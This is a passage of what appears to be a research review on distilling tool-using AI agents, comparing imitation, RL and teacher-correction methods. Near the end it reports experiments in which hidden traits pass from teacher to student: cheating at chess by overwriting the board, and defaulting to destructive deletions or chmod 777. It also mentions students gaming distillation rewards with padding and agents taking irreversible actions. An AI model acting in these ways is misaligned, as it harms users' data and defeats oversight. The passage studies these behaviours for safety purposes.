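| Unsolvable tasks only | 38.9% | 36.5% | 99.2% |
| Varied wording only | 14.9% | 34.2% | 2.1% |
| All three | 4.1% | 5.3% | 99.6% |

Refusal is the clearest case of a gap in coverage. The student almost always refused when its training data included demonstrations of refusal, and almost never did otherwise. Examples of recovery from errors didn't help, even though they also contain error messages. Performance on redirected calls depended almost as heavily on one kind of example. By contrast, no single disturbance solved the forbidden-tool problem, but each of the three helped, and varied wording helped most.

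The figures for redirected calls need some caution, because the 45.3% loss under ordinary imitation doesn't match the detailed results for any of the three tools tested, where the largest loss is 40.6%. The summary of PAFT also gives a 28.0% loss for reversed dependencies under ordinary imitation, but the detailed results give 51.8%. The 28.0% figure matches the move to medical facilities, so it is unclear whether PAFT helps with reversed dependencies.

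Several of the disturbances closely resemble the tests. Students practise following messages about outdated tools and refusing after fatal errors, and the tests contain such messages and errors too. The team generated the disturbances without using the specific variations in the test set, which rules out simple copying of test items, but the kinds of failure are the same. The forbidden tool is a better test of transfer, because training varied the wording of each description but kept it true to what the tool did, whereas the test gave a familiar name a new meaning. A low loss there suggests that the student had started to read descriptions.

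### Refusing too much

The 99.6% refusal rate is hard to interpret because Lv and colleagues don't report how often the student refuses tasks it could do. It didn't refuse everything, since the PAFT student still answered most questions when a tool returned an error and named a replacement. It had evidently learned to distinguish that message from a fatal error. The task is harder when the error doesn't suggest a replacement, because the student has to look through the list for another tool or try again later. A student trained on many examples of refusal might give up too early in that case, which the PAFT results don't cover.

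*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures both kinds of mistake with 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments. The tasks in each pair differ by one change to the request, the tools or the environment, which makes it wrong to go ahead with the second task. An agent gets credit only if it completes the first task and refuses or asks for clarification on the second. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores 0%, and one that chooses at random scores at most 25%.

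The best of 17 released models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of the pairs right, and 13 models scored below 50%. Skill at ordinary tasks was largely unrelated to skill at abstaining. Some agents recognised the problem only after taking an irreversible step, such as cancelling a flight before noticing that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. This suggests that demonstrations of refusal should also vary the point at which the problem becomes visible. In PAFT it always appears as an error message after a call.

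Changing the RL student's training would be just as useful. Lv and colleagues added disturbances only to the imitation data, so they compare an imitation student trained on those disturbances with an RL student that was never rewarded for refusing. The ASTRA students' recovery on tasks with missing tools suggests that RL can also teach a student to refuse if the tasks require it.

### Does imitation memorise?

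OpenAgent belongs to a wider dispute that takes its slogan from *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025). In that paper, Chu, Zhai and colleagues gave a model with 11 billion weights some imitation training (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT), then continued with either more imitation or RL. In one task, the model combined the values of four playing cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings counted as 10 in training and as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In another, it learned to navigate city streets with compass directions such as "north" and then had to use relative ones such as "left".

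Under the new navigation rule, the model initially chose the right step 80.8% of the time. RL raised this to 91.8%, and more imitation cut it to 1.3%. In the card game, RL raised the success rate from 11.5% to 15.0%, while imitation lowered it to 3.4%. Versions of both tasks with images gave the same pattern. Chu and colleagues also found that RL worked only after imitation had stabilised the format of the model's answers. However, *PRIOR* (2026) reports that RL does not always preserve tool use learned by imitation.

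The fall from 80.8% to 1.3% resembles the collapse of some students when tool names changed, and it may have the same cause. In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) trained students on the same card game and on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The students learned Sokoban with the commands "up", "down", "left" and "right", and were tested with instructions that replaced these with numbers or letters. Their success rate on this test rose briefly during training, then fell almost to zero.

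The team then built a deceptive version of the puzzle, in which the instructions asked for numbers but the program accepted only the original words. The students did nearly as well as in ordinary Sokoban. They could still solve the puzzle but had learned to ignore instructions that never varied in training. When the team assigned four random words to the directions in each training example and explained them in the prompt, the students did much better with unfamiliar commands, and their success in the deceptive version fell sharply.

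OpenAgent's system prompt is also fixed. It lists twelve tools and their descriptions, so a student can learn the tools once and then ignore the list. PAFT prevents this by varying the wording, and it was the most effective single remedy for the forbidden tool. But a fixed prompt doesn't explain why the RL student coped better, since it had the same list. The RL student may have kept more of the original model's habit of reading instructions, because RL changed a model's behaviour less than imitation did in earlier studies that Lin and colleagues summarise.

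### Training time, data and base model

In 2026, two teams responded to Chu and colleagues with experiments on written reasoning without tools. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 20,480 mathematics problems with long solutions from a larger model. After one pass through the data, the student had improved at mathematics but gained little or got worse on several other tests. With more training, those scores recovered and in most cases passed the starting level. After eight passes, the score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, had risen from 44.1% to 63.3%. Researchers who stopped training at the low point would conclude that imitation doesn't generalise.

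OpenAgent's results contain traces of the same pattern. Lv and colleagues write that the imitation student became less robust during training, but its accuracy on the forbidden price tool rose from 21.1% at step 200 to 40.8% at step 800. With two of the three tools in that test, it also kept a larger share of its usual accuracy at the end than at step 200. Longer training might have helped further, but it couldn't be expected to teach refusal, because the data contained no refusals. The refusal rate stayed at or below 0.3% throughout.

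Ren and colleagues found that the data and the base model also mattered. A set of lower-quality mathematics solutions reduced the 14B student's score on a programming test from 37.5% to 20.4%, while the checked long solutions raised it to 55.1%. Long solutions to even a simple arithmetic game raised it to 43.8%, perhaps because they showed the student how to check its work and abandon a bad approach. Weaker base models gained little from the same data and tended to copy the length of the solutions more than the method. Students trained on long reasoning also became more likely to comply with harmful requests.

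Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, argue that earlier comparisons used too little data for imitation. RL makes several attempts at each problem (eight in their experiments), while an imitation set often contains only one solution. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on twelve other kinds of reasoning. RL raised the average score from 33.8 to 43.8, and imitation with one solution per problem raised it less. When the imitation set contained as many correct solutions as RL had found, about 39,000, the student scored close to the RL student. Adding about 98,000 incorrect attempts to match everything RL had used closed the remaining gap. As in the experiments on failed tool-use trajectories, wrong attempts seem to contain many useful steps.

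Some of the original gap may reflect answer format rather than reasoning. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options, the student trained on one Qwen3-14B solution per problem scored 1.1%, well below random guessing, while the RL student scored 45.7%. A score below chance usually means that a model isn't answering in the expected format, so RL may have preserved or taught a usable format as much as it improved reasoning.

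Hou and colleagues attribute the benefit of more data to the methods it covers. They used a language model to label the solutions and found 138 methods, many of them rare. Larger datasets contained more of the rare methods, and students trained on them used those methods more often on other tests. The team also analyses a much simplified one-layer model in which each question has $K$ correct methods. They prove that, as $K$ grows, imitation generalises almost perfectly to problems that need a method whose share of the demonstrations is at least $1/\log K$, but succeeds at most half the time on problems that need methods with a share of at most $1/K$. With 100 methods, these thresholds are about 22% and 1%. In the same model, RL learns every method equally well.

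RL's theoretical advantage depends on the favorable assumption that the student receives credit for the total probability of all correct answers, so it learns even from methods it would rarely try. A real student earns a reward only for attempts it makes, and may never find a rare method that a teacher's trajectory can show it. The theory's account of imitation fits OpenAgent better, since the clean demonstrations contained no refusals and the student almost never refused.

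In both replies that report imitation matching or beating RL, some of the demonstrations came from models already trained with RL. Lin and colleagues took their worked solutions from a model trained with RL on each game, and they credit those solutions with most of the improvement on harder puzzles. In Hou and colleagues' best mixture, 90% of the data came from a copy of the student model that had been trained with RL. Imitation can evidently pass on much of what a model learns through RL, but these results don't show that developers could do without RL.

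The wider literature is just as divided. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) cites work on both sides and reports that bugs in a training framework caused some claimed improvements over plain imitation followed by RL. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) accepts that RL has an advantage in models that work with images and tries to reduce that advantage by filtering the imitation data.

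### Reinforcement learning in unfamiliar environments

RL helps less when the whole environment changes. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters in one of five environments at a time (web shopping, search questions, a crafting game, household tasks and a grid world) and tested them in all five. The 7B model's score rose by an average of 41 points in the environment used for training and 3.4 points in the other four. The 3B model's score rose by 51 and 3.3 points, respectively.

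Transfer depended on what the environments had in common. Training on search questions raised the 7B model's score in the online shop from 28.6 to 47.1, because the model learned to search for key details instead of pasting the whole request into the search box. Training in BabyAI, the grid world, lowered the shop score to 10.3. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step. Xi and colleagues found that the student had come to depend on this list, another shortcut learned without a teacher, and so failed to produce valid actions in environments without one.

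Some of the other failures resemble those in OpenAgent. When the student trained on search was tested on search questions, 23.8% of its errors involved guessing or fabrication. A student trained on household tasks kept repeating nearly the same query when given search questions, while a student trained on search made its queries more specific and recovered.

Xi and colleagues didn't train comparable students by imitation, so their results can't show whether imitation or RL transfers better. They do show that RL also has a coverage problem, since a student learns from whatever its training environment rewards and allows. Adding environments helped. When the team trained a student in one environment after another, it usually learned the new one without losing much of its skill in the old, and training on five in succession gave results similar to training on all five together.

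## Experiments in which the student acts and the teacher corrects

In several training methods, the student makes its own attempts and the teacher corrects them, rates them token by token or provides trajectories to compare them with. When such a method beats plain imitation at the same student size, the difference roughly estimates how much performance students lose by training only on situations the teacher encountered.

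### Correcting the earliest mistake

Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs*, call their method SCoRe. Their teacher was Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, and both teacher and student could run Python code and search the web. Training has six steps:

1. The teacher records trajectories for about a fifth of the tasks, and the student imitates the successful ones. This gives it enough skill to attempt the rest.
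2. The student attempts a new task on its own.
3. If the answer is wrong, the teacher reads the whole attempt, finds the earliest wrong step and rewrites only that step.
4. The student continues from the rewritten step. If it goes wrong again, the teacher corrects the next error, up to five times.
5. The student trains on the corrected attempts that reached the right answer, using the usual imitation loss.
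6. RL follows, with each attempt starting just before one of the student's old mistakes. The student earns most for a correct final answer, 0.5 for reproducing the teacher's correction and 0.1 for a well-formed step that at least differs from the old mistake.

In the timetable example, the student might make a call with the date written as "03/03/26". The teacher would replace that call with one containing "2026-03-03", and the student would then read the departures and answer. Most of the resulting trajectory would be the student's own text.

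In the table below, the first three columns show averages over eight tests of mathematics and factual questions, on which the teacher scored 51.1. The last column shows the average over four tests that need longer searches, on which the teacher scored 27.3.

| Training | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B, longer searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 38.3 | 43.0 | 37.3 | 22.8 |
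| Corrected attempts | 42.0 | 46.1 | 40.1 | 25.4 |
| Imitation, then ordinary RL | 41.5 | 48.2 | 41.5 | 22.2 |
| Corrected attempts, then SCoRe's RL | 46.7 | 52.3 | 47.5 | 30.5 |

Training with corrected attempts beat plain imitation by about three points for every student. The 7B student scored 41.7 after the first step, which used a fifth of the teacher's trajectories. Imitating the full set raised its score to only 43.0, while adding corrected attempts raised it to 46.1.

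RL contributed twice as much as the corrections, and much of its benefit came from starting close to the old mistake. When attempts began at the start of the task instead, the 7B student scored 48.4, about the same as with ordinary RL after imitation. (Most of the scores for ordinary RL come from another team's paper, so that comparison is loose.)

The three-point gain can't be attributed only to covering situations missing from the teacher's trajectories, because the corrected attempts are also written mostly in the student's own style. SCoRe also removes the wrong step from the trajectory, so the student learns how to avoid the mistake but not how to recover from it. DAgger would show the student how the teacher recovers.

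The corrections can also contain information that the student had no way to find. In one training example, the student had to name an award earned by the performer of "Smoke on the Water". It found several real awards and chose one, but the reference answer was the Rock and Roll Hall of Fame. The teacher had seen that answer when it looked for the error, and it replaced the student's step with a search for that honour. The student then finished correctly, so the correction passed the check, although nothing in the earlier steps suggested searching for the Hall of Fame. In theory, students learn to guess when their teachers have information that they lack. Lyu and colleagues give this as an ordinary example of their data and don't report how common such cases are.

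### Rating every token

In *on-policy distillation*, the teacher writes nothing. The student makes an attempt, and the teacher computes how probable it would have found each token. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\left[\sum_t m_t \log \frac{p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{q(y_t \mid y_{<t})}\right]$$

where $p_\theta$ is the student's probability, $q$ is the teacher's and $m_t$ is the mask that leaves out tool outputs. The average is over attempts the student makes itself. Suppose the student gives the first token of a badly formatted date a probability of 0.6 and the teacher gives it 0.01. That token adds $\log 60$, or about 4.1, and training makes it less probable. A token to which the teacher gives 0.9 adds −0.4, and training makes it more probable.

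This quantity is the *reverse KL divergence*. Ordinary imitation minimises the forward version, which penalises the student for giving low probability to anything the teacher does. The reverse version penalises the student for doing things the teacher wouldn't, so a small student can drop some of the teacher's methods and concentrate on those it can manage.

The method needs the teacher's probabilities for text that another model wrote, and the teacher and student normally have to split text into the same tokens. Lyu and colleagues therefore used Qwen3-32B as the teacher for their Qwen3-8B student. On the longer searches, that student scored 24.2, between the scores for plain imitation and corrected attempts.

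### Checking a call before it runs

By the time the teacher rates a bad tool call, the harness has already run it, and the result affects everything that follows. In *Persistent Teacher Anchoring for Tool-Using Agents* (Park, Song and colleagues, 2026), the teacher intervenes earlier. The student proposes a short span of text, and the teacher accepts each token that is among its own most probable choices. The teacher replaces the first token that isn't with its top choice and discards the rest of the span, and the student continues from there. The harness runs a call only after the teacher has checked the whole turn. The student then trains to match the teacher's probabilities at every position in the accepted text, with observations masked.

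They tested this as preparation for RL, using 32B teachers with a 1.7B student that searched for text and a 2B student that zoomed in on images. The table gives two measures after the same amount of RL: the average score over four attempts per question, and the share of questions solved in at least one of the four.

| Preparation | Search, average | Search, any of four | Images, average | Images, any of four |
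|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5 | 32.7 | 61.9 | 68.1 |
| On-policy distillation | 23.3 | 32.1 | 58.3 | 67.2 |
| Persistent Teacher Anchoring | 24.5 | 34.6 | 63.6 | 70.0 |

Both students scored slightly lower with on-policy distillation than with RL alone, and slightly higher with anchoring. Each student was trained only once, so differences of a point or two could be chance, and there was no plain imitation student for comparison. Anchoring's gain over on-policy distillation was largest on MuSiQue, whose questions require connecting several documents. The average there rose from 8.2 to 10.9. A bad early search does more damage on these questions than on a question that needs only one search.

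A second experiment gives clearer evidence about tool calls. The student wrote about nine in ten tokens in the accepted text, and the teacher's replacements inside tool calls made up 0.82% of tokens on the image tasks. Yet when the team blocked those replacements and changed nothing else, the student's average score before RL fell from 61.0 to 51.2. This fits the theoretical point that a few decisive tokens can matter more than a low average loss.

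With anchoring, the teacher repairs bad calls before they run, so the student never sees the errors they would have caused. These scores don't measure that drawback. Park and colleagues rely on the later RL stage to expose the student to such errors and didn't test recovery separately.

### Turning trajectories into rewards

A teacher's recordings can also guide RL without any imitation. Choi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *MENTOR*, let the student solve mathematics problems in its own way and reward it by

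$$R = w_c R_c + w_a R_a + w_v R_v$$

Each $R$ is 1 or 0, and the $w$ terms are fixed weights. The student earns $R_c$ for the right answer, $R_a$ for using the same set of tools as the teacher in any order, and $R_v$ if all its calls run without error. The teacher was Qwen3-235B-Thinking. Scores for a Qwen2.5-7B student follow. BFCL and the search questions use tools that were absent from training.

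| Training | Mathematics | BFCL V4 | Search questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.3 | 26.4 | 14.1 |
| Imitation | 22.5 | 26.5 | 14.6 |
| RL, correct answers only | 26.1 | 32.9 | 18.9 |
| RL, MENTOR's reward | 28.6 | 33.5 | 20.7 |

Most of the improvement over imitation came from RL itself. The teacher's trajectories added 0.6 points on BFCL and about 2 on the other tests. The trajectories mattered more when the reward also penalised failed calls. In a separate set of runs, a reward for correct answers and error-free calls lowered the score on search questions from 18.2 to 8.6, because a student can avoid errors by not calling tools. Adding the reward for matching the teacher's set of tools raised the score to 21.1.

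For a developer whose teacher is closed, the main practical difference between these methods is what the teacher has to provide.

| Method | What the teacher provides | Needs token probabilities? |
|---|---|---|
| SCoRe | The earliest error and a rewritten step | No |
| MENTOR | Complete trajectories | No |
| On-policy distillation | A rating for each token the student wrote | Yes |
| Persistent Teacher Anchoring | Its probabilities for every next token | Yes |

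### Imitation with better tuning

Much of the reported advantage of on-policy training may come from weak imitation baselines. Xie and colleagues tuned each method separately, using teachers made by applying RL to the student's own starting model. An 8B student recovered 99.0% of its teachers' advantage on household, shopping and database tasks with imitation, and 99.3% with on-policy distillation. On-policy distillation used 23.1 times as many GPU-hours, or 14.8 times as many on a mixture that included mathematics. These figures exclude the one-time GPU-hours for recording the teachers. Most of the extra time went into generating the student's attempts.

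The imitation student's validation score varied by up to 11.3 points across the five learning rates tested, and its best rate was about five times the best rate for on-policy training. Using one rate for both methods can therefore put one of them at a serious disadvantage. Imitation also benefited more from a success filter than on-policy training did.

The same team then repeated four published comparisons: Open-MOPD, SKD, TCOD and ReOPD. They tuned both methods and trained the imitation students only on successful trajectories.

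| Comparison | Published lead of on-policy distillation | Lead after tuning and filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Open-MOPD | 5.5 | 0.5 |
| SKD | 6.6 | 2.8 |
| TCOD | 34.3 | 2.8 |
| ReOPD | 6.0 | 0.1 |

For three of the four, the team tuned on the same benchmarks it reported, which could inflate both methods' scores. But the leads shrank in every case, so SCoRe's three-point advantage over imitation is somewhat suspect too. Lyu and colleagues report a single learning rate for imitation and corrected attempts. That rate is close to the one that worked best for Xie and colleagues' 8B imitation student, so a badly tuned baseline is less likely, though the two teams used different models and data.

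*Teacher-Guided Tool Learning for Small Language Models via Bidirectional KL Constraints* (Gao, Luo and colleagues, 2026) compares training on recorded teacher trajectories with on-policy distillation for students of 0.5B, 1.5B and 3B parameters. On BFCL V4, the two methods scored within 0.6 points of each other at every size, but on API-Bank, another test of tool calls, on-policy distillation led by 10.6, 3.0 and 2.8 points. The smallest student gained most, perhaps because it makes more mistakes that the recordings don't cover.

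Their own method combines RL with some imitation of complete demonstrations throughout training, and asks the teacher to rate only low-reward attempts. With the 0.5B student, it scored 19.0 on BFCL, compared with 16.5 when the teacher rated every attempt and 13.3 when it rated a random selection. Teacher ratings seem to help most where the student has failed, and may interfere with attempts that already work.

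### When the teacher's ratings mislead

In theory, training in the student's own situations should help most when the student can't fully represent its teacher, but results were mixed for the 1.7B student that Xie and colleagues paired with 8B teachers. Imitation recovered nearly all of the teachers' advantage on agent tasks but made the student much worse at other tasks. On-policy distillation recovered only 73.3% of the advantage but lowered the student's scores on other tasks by just 3.3 points. A developer with a much larger teacher may therefore have to choose between teaching the student new tasks thoroughly and preserving its old abilities.

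One reason on-policy training can struggle is that a teacher's ratings are useful only if it prefers the student's correct attempts to its wrong ones. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation*, measured this preference, which they call *informativeness*:

$$\mathcal{I} = \mathbb{E}\left[\overline{\Delta\ell} \mid \text{correct}\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[\overline{\Delta\ell} \mid \text{wrong}\right]$$

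Here $\overline{\Delta\ell}$ is the teacher's rating of each token, $\log(q/p_\theta)$, averaged over an attempt. A positive value means that the ratings favour correct attempts.

In one experiment, a 1.7B student was trained on mathematics problems separately with each of four teachers. The strongest teacher, a 4B model trained with RL, produced the worst student, whose accuracy on a set of competition problems stayed near 2%. This teacher's informativeness was negative throughout, so its ratings pushed the student towards wrong answers. The best teacher was a 1.7B model trained with RL, whose ratings also favoured wrong attempts at first but later favoured correct ones. The strongest teacher's poor result resembles the capacity gap in students trained on fixed data, but here the teacher must also judge text it would never have written.

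Students could also improve their average rating without improving their answers. Suppose a wrong attempt has 100 tokens whose ratings total −50, an average of −0.5. If the student adds 900 tokens of padding rated zero, the average rises to −0.05. Other students learned to write a safe opening, such as "We are given the problem", and stop. Wang and colleagues prevented both habits by limiting how much any single token's rating could count. Their experiments didn't involve tools. Tool observations would give the student more ways to reach text unfamiliar to the teacher.

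### Imitation before reinforcement learning

SCoRe begins with imitation because a student has to make gradable attempts before anyone can correct or reward them. Without that preparation, the reward in Verma's first serious RL run stayed at 0.000 for 156 steps (*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, 2026). The algorithm, GRPO, makes several attempts at each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The model failed every time, so no attempt scored above the average and there was nothing to reinforce.

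Verma fixed that run by starting with an easier task and gradually increasing the difficulty. The book also advises running imitation before RL, because it teaches the form of a good answer and exposes faults in the data or code with little compute. But imitation can't make every task suitable for RL. A 14B model that Verma later trained to repair software passed a test in only about 5% of attempts and stopped improving. Extra rewards for activities such as running commands and producing edits led it to do more of both without fixing the bugs. Verma then turned to on-policy distillation, which doesn't need the student to succeed, but has so far tested it only on school mathematics, where the gain was about one point.

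The initial trajectories also affect what RL does later. For *PRIOR*, a team at Berkeley and Meta trained three copies of a 7B model that could zoom in on images and run code. Each copy imitated 2,000 trajectories of similar total length, 1,500 of which used tools. The tool-using trajectories contained one call each for the first copy, two or three for the second, and at least four for the third. The team then gave all three copies identical RL that rewarded only correct answers.

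| Calls per tool-using trajectory | Attempts using tools, before → after RL | Accuracy with tools available, before → after RL | Accuracy with tools removed, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.7% → 75.0% | 59.3% → 67.7% | 67.7% |
| 2 or 3 | 58.5% → 20.8% | 47.4% → 67.7% | 70.6% |
| 4 or more | 50.6% → 5.4% | 43.5% → 66.2% | 68.9% |

The three students reached nearly the same final accuracy, but one used tools in three quarters of its attempts and another in one in twenty. When a student did use tools, it kept the habits of its first trajectories. After RL, the three averaged 1.3, 3.0 and 6.3 calls per tool-using attempt. RL had changed how often they used tools much more than how they used them. None of the students did better with tools than without, so the first student's more frequent tool use wasn't a sign of greater skill.

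In a simplified model of RL, the team derived how the share of attempts that use tools, $I$, changes during training:

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = I(1-I)(C-D)$$

$C$ is the success rate of attempts that use tools, and $D$ is the success rate of attempts that don't. If $C$ is 40% and $D$ is 60%, tool use declines no matter how many tool calls the teacher demonstrated.

The team suspects that the students trained on longer trajectories used tools badly because their training data contained too little reasoning before each call. The one-call trajectories averaged 623 tokens of reasoning before a call, while those with at least four calls averaged 161. To test this explanation, the team filtered the set with at least four calls, keeping only the trajectories with the most reasoning before each call. Training repeatedly on this subset, a quarter of the original text, gave better results after RL on all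 five benchmarks than training on the whole set. If the explanation is right, trajectories from a closed teacher with hidden reasoning could prepare a student poorly for RL even when they teach the correct calls.

### Help at run time without training

A student can sometimes use a teacher's experience without any change to its own weights. *Agent Memory Distillation* (2026) gives a small model three kinds of material from a teacher's trajectories while it works: plans for whole tasks, concrete examples of subtasks, and notes on functions. On AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, adding the subtask examples to the plans raised Qwen3-4B's score by 25.0 points, and function notes added less. GPT-5-mini was the most effective teacher for this student, so the method works with a closed model as the teacher.

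The student scored about the same on AppWorld with notes from its own attempts as with no notes at all, so the source of the notes was essential. This suggests that the student lacked knowledge of how to carry out the subtasks, because it could use that knowledge once it was provided. Training on the same trajectories would store some of the knowledge in the weights, which saves space in the input but makes the knowledge harder to update when a tool changes.

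If a student still fails when shown good examples, the limit is more probably its capacity, but even that isn't conclusive. Lyu and colleagues set aside 200 tasks that their student hadn't solved after five corrections. Training on corrected attempts at other tasks brought its success rate on these to 17.3% in mathematics and 20.4% in search, and RL raised the rates to 24.3% and 26.3%. Some of these successes may be luck on a second try, but when the team examined 50 tasks that became solvable after RL, they attributed only 12% of the earlier failures to unstable output, such as a malformed call. In most of the other cases, the student had learned to break the problem down better, search more effectively or verify its answer.

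Training may also make an existing ability more reliable without adding a new one. Wang and colleagues let their student models attempt each mathematics problem up to 1,024 times. On-policy distillation clearly helped when students had up to 64 attempts, but with more attempts the untrained model gradually caught up. It could already produce the correct solutions, and the teacher had made them easier to find. After all of Lyu and colleagues' training, the student still couldn't solve about three quarters of the 200 tasks that corrections hadn't solved, and a larger student may be the only remedy for those.

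## Experiments on unwanted traits that pass to the student

A student can also learn traits from its teacher that the developer did not intend it to learn. To study this, researchers have deliberately given teachers a flaw, removed visible signs of it from the training data and tested whether the students still acquired it.

### A preference hidden in numbers

The best-known result concerns ordinary text. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues told a model that it loved a certain animal, then had it continue lists of numbers. Nief, Fu and colleagues repeated the procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). They discarded replies containing anything but numbers, trained a student, which was a copy of the original model, on 10,000 of the rest, and asked the student for its favourite animal. It sometimes shared the teacher's preference. In *Regularization Amplifies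 Subliminal Learning* (2026), a student trained on a million number sequences from a cat-loving teacher named the cat in 57% to 80% of its answers.

There was an important condition. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, note that Cloud and colleagues' preference for owls passed between models with the same base model, but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. A theoretical argument, which Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, summarise, suggests why. Suppose teacher and student start from the same weights, and fine-tuning then shifts the teacher's weights by a small amount $d$. On any input, the two models' outputs differ by about $Jd$, where $J$ describes how the output depends on each weight. A training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student's weights by $\eta J^\top J d$, where $\eta$ is the step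 size, and

$$d \cdot \eta J^\top J d = \eta\,\|Jd\|^2 \ge 0$$

The step therefore never moves the student against the teacher's shift, whatever the input is about. A student that imitates the teacher's numbers can also pick up part of what the teacher learned about cats. The argument fails for models with different starting weights, because their outputs differ for many reasons besides the teacher's shift.

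Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared when they trained all of the student's weights instead of using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. Tang and colleagues found that traits still passed to the student when they trained all of its weights, though their model was much smaller.

Number sequences can also transmit more complicated behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues modified a teacher model to cheat at computer chess, for example by overwriting the state of the board. Students trained on its number sequences tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model.

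### A teacher with a habit of deleting

Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, tested whether the same thing happens with tool use. Their main experiment had five steps:

1. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 150 tasks in which deletion was the right action. This model became the teacher.
2. The teacher wrote 400 short plans for harmless tasks, such as listing records or writing reports. Its tool list still included tools for deletion.
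3. A filter discarded every plan that named a destructive tool or contained a word such as "delete", "purge" or "wipe".
4. A fresh copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct trained on the remaining plans.
5. The student received 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with an account that showed unusual login activity. The team recorded whether its first substantive action was destructive, like deleting the account, or harmless, like flagging it for review.

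Any fine-tuning might change how a model handles such tasks, so the team also trained control students. The random control learned from a teacher trained on unrelated harmless tasks. The matched control learned from a teacher trained on the same 150 tasks, but with each destructive tool replaced by a reversible one, such as archiving a file instead of deleting it.

The team repeated the test in an environment where the tools really ran and the student could act over several turns. They also tested two other habits. In one experiment, the teacher always fixed file permissions with `chmod`. In the other, it used `chmod 777`, which gives every user full access to a file. All figures are percentages.

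| Test | Base model | Random control | Matched control | Student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single plan: destructive first action | 1.2 | 16.4 | 6.9 | 35.5 |
| Several turns: destructive first action | 3.2 | 5.1 | 4.9 | 24.9 |
| Several turns: something destroyed by the end | 6.4 | 5.4 | 11.2 | 33.9 |
| Shell commands: `chmod` first | 5 | 5 | – | 30 |
| TerminalBench: `chmod 777` first | 0 | – | – | 7.7 |

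The random control shows that almost half of the increase in the single-plan test was unrelated to deletion. Training on terse plans taught students to commit to an action immediately, and some of those actions were destructive. When students could look things up first, both controls fell almost to the base model's rate, but the biased teacher's student stayed 20 points above the matched control. That gap is the best evidence that the teacher's deletion habit passed to the student.

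The evidence from shell commands is weaker. The `chmod` test had only 20 tasks, and the increase ranged from 0 to 45 points across five pairs of teacher and student. On TerminalBench, the student chose `chmod 777` first in 2 of 26 tasks, which Dang and colleagues say they can't distinguish from noise. Even the main result varied across three training runs, with rates of 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8%. The plans in that experiment were also much simpler than most tool-use trajectories, averaging about 11 words with no tool outputs.

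Ordinary tests would not have revealed the habit. The student scored 65.7% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and 73.2% on school mathematics, compared with 68.4% and 70.4% for the base model. It also mostly followed explicit prohibitions, such as a legal hold on an account. The habit appeared when the instructions left the choice open. A student can evidently copy a teacher's default choices as well as its skill, and a benchmark that measures only task success may miss them.

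### Why checking trajectories one by one isn't enough

Dang and colleagues had a language model check the remaining plans for any hint of destruction. It removed one of the 1,200 plans, and the students trained on the rest were no safer.

The audit correctly passed a plan that uses `generate_report()` to write a report, since that plan is harmless. But two teachers can differ in how often they choose a tool, which words they prefer or which tasks are missing from their data. Training adds up the loss over the whole collection, so a student can learn these proportions even when no single example reveals them, just as 400 tosses can show that a coin is biased when one toss can't.

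Given one plan from the biased teacher and one from the matched control's teacher, simple classifiers could tell which was which about 85% to 88% of the time from wording alone, and 73% to 78% of the time from the sequence of tools. These statistical differences didn't necessarily pass the habit to the student. The biased teacher's remaining plans used slightly more cautious tools than the control's, so a student that copied only the visible choices should have become safer.

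The filter can also create a signal through what it removes. Suppose a teacher proposes deletion whenever a task mentions old records, and the filter discards all of those plans. The student then trains on many plans for reading and reporting but none that archive an old record. Every remaining plan is harmless, but the missing tasks are the ones on which the teacher would have deleted something.

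In the three main runs, the filter discarded 84%, 39% and 68% of the biased teacher's plans, leaving examples for only 22, 52 and 38 of the 60 tasks. It discarded at most three of a control teacher's 400 plans. The more plans a run lost, the more destructive its student was. Filtering may not be the cause, though, because a teacher with a stronger habit would lose more plans and might also pass on more of the habit by some other route. Students could also pick up the habit without heavy filtering. With larger Qwen models, the filter kept most of the data, but the destructive rate still rose from 3.8% to 33.1% with 14 billion weights and from 6.6% to 22.8% with 32 billion. The team couldn't identify what carried the habit.

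A success filter also removes examples according to what the teacher did, so it could leave a similar pattern. Dang and colleagues recommend testing both teacher and student on ambiguous tasks instead of relying on data inspection.

### Closed teachers and unrelated students

The teacher and student in the main agent experiment started from the same weights, so the experiment meets the condition from the work on numbers. A developer who trains a student on recorded trajectories from another company's closed model usually can't meet that condition.

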